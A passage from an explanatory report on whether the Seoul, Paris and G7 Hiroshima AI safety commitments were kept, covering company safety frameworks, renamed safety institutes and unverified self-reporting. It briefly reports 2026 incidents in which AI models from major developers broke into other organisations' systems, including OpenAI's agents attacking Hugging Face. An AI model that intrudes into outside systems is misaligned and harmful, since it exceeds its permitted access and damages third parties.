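| Published no framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of the 20 companies had done roughly what they promised. Some needed no prompting, since Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind did so days before the Seoul summit. The deadline probably did affect Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which all published in February 2025, within about a week of the Paris summit. xAI's document was only a draft, and the company then missed its own deadline for finishing it. Mistral, a French company, had published nothing when the French government hosted the summit.

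By 2026 some of these promises had become legal duties. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments when the companies signed them, but said that formal regulation would have to back them up. Since January 2026 California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice, which Mistral signed in 2025, also asks developers of the most capable models to write one. These rules don't cover every Seoul signatory. No government seems to have published a full count of who has complied, and the original promise didn't make any official responsible for keeping one.

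A company's promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check than its promise to publish a framework, because each company judges itself and can rewrite its framework. OpenAI revised its framework in 2025 to let itself relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

The incidents of 2026 are the best available evidence on whether the frameworks reduced risk, and they are discouraging. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all published frameworks before their models broke into other organisations' systems, so publishing a framework didn't ensure that a company isolated its test machines properly. The frameworks may still have prevented worse accidents, and a company without one might not have disclosed a break-in.

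### The safety institutes and their new names

Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes in November 2023. At Seoul the following May, leaders agreed to connect such institutes in an international network, and they later did so. Canada and South Korea founded institutes in November 2024, and Australia announced one a year later. Some members also funded the work, including Canada, which committed 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. By the test above, this is one of leaders' better-kept promises on frontier AI.

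Several of the institutes have since changed their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and in October 2026 the Trump administration renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

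Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, saw the first two changes as part of a wider move from safety towards innovation and competition. This description seems to fit the American institute better than the British one, which went on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. The US Commerce Department gave its institute the new task of guarding American technology against what it considered unnecessary regulation by foreign governments. The institute can still run good tests, but other countries have reason to wonder whether it would publish a result that embarrassed an American company.

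The network now works mainly on methods. Britain coordinates it, and members run joint exercises and compare how they test models. In July 2025 they practised evaluating AI agents, focusing on leaks of sensitive information and on cybersecurity. The subject proved relevant a year later, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. However, the network can't make a developer submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Signatories of the Paris Declaration want it to make test results easier to compare, which it can do.

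### The Hiroshima reports

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process shows how a promise can get a perfect score without much checking. In 2023, leaders told ministers to set up the process by the end of the year. The ministers did, and the G7 Research Group scored the commitment at 100%. The process produced a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, but Rapson thought it was weakly worded. The code recommended security controls without specifying them, and it came with no funding.

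In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary reporting framework for the code to any organisation that develops advanced AI. The first reports appeared that April, from American companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI and from Japanese ones such as Fujitsu and NEC. By the time the OECD's Mathias Cormann spoke about the framework in New Delhi, 25 organisations had submitted reports. Many of them don't build frontier models, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the reports cover.

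The OECD publishes organisations' answers to a questionnaire on how they identify and manage risks, protect their systems, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and pay for safety research. Customers and researchers can compare the answers, and a company may find it awkward to abandon a procedure it has described publicly.

Nobody checks whether organisations' answers to the Hiroshima questionnaire are true. According to Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, an organisation that completes it can use the Hiroshima brand even if its facts are wrong or its practices poor. The framework's website says the brand is not an endorsement, but customers who see it on a product may not read that disclaimer. Tech Policy Press suggested a council of governments, companies and outside experts to review the reports and identify the best practices. An easier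 first step would be to ask companies for evidence supporting a few randomly chosen reports each year.

Governments have reported a little on their own progress. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, a page from Canada's industry department (ISED), describes how members are carrying out their 2025 promises on AI for small businesses. It is a good model in that it gives a sum and a period for a Canadian programme, $174 million over three years. But members reported "existing and planned" investments together, so readers can't tell which investments resulted from the summit.

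### Signs that a process is failing

Some problems are visible well before a final score:

- New texts repeat old promises. At Apulia in 2024 leaders promised the same action plan on AI at work twice in one text, and at Kananaskis they promised to advance it. Returning to a hard problem can be a sign of persistence, so it is worth checking whether the later text adds a date, a sum or a result.
- Old promises disappear without any report. The Évian leaders didn't reaffirm the 70 commitments on AI and quantum technology that they or their predecessors had made a year earlier.
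- Less senior people attend, or nobody does. Six leaders, including Trump, skipped the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025. Earlier that year his administration had cancelled plans for staff of the American AI safety institute to go to the Paris summit.
- Deadlines pass without consequences. Six companies had no framework to show after the Seoul deadline, and they faced no penalty. Governments still accepted Mistral's signature on the Paris Declaration in 2026.
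- The subject changes while the process carries on. G7 leaders made twice as many AI commitments at Kananaskis as at Charlevoix, but far fewer of them dealt with risk.
- Participants assess themselves. An organisation can earn the Hiroshima brand with answers that nobody has verified.

Good attendance can also be a misleading sign of progress. Every G7 leader came to Évian and stayed for the AI session, but it produced no general commitments on AI. A quiet period doesn't always mean that a forum has given up on the subject. The G7 made only two commitments on AI from 2019 to 2022, but after ChatGPT made the subject urgent, leaders made 31 in the next two years.
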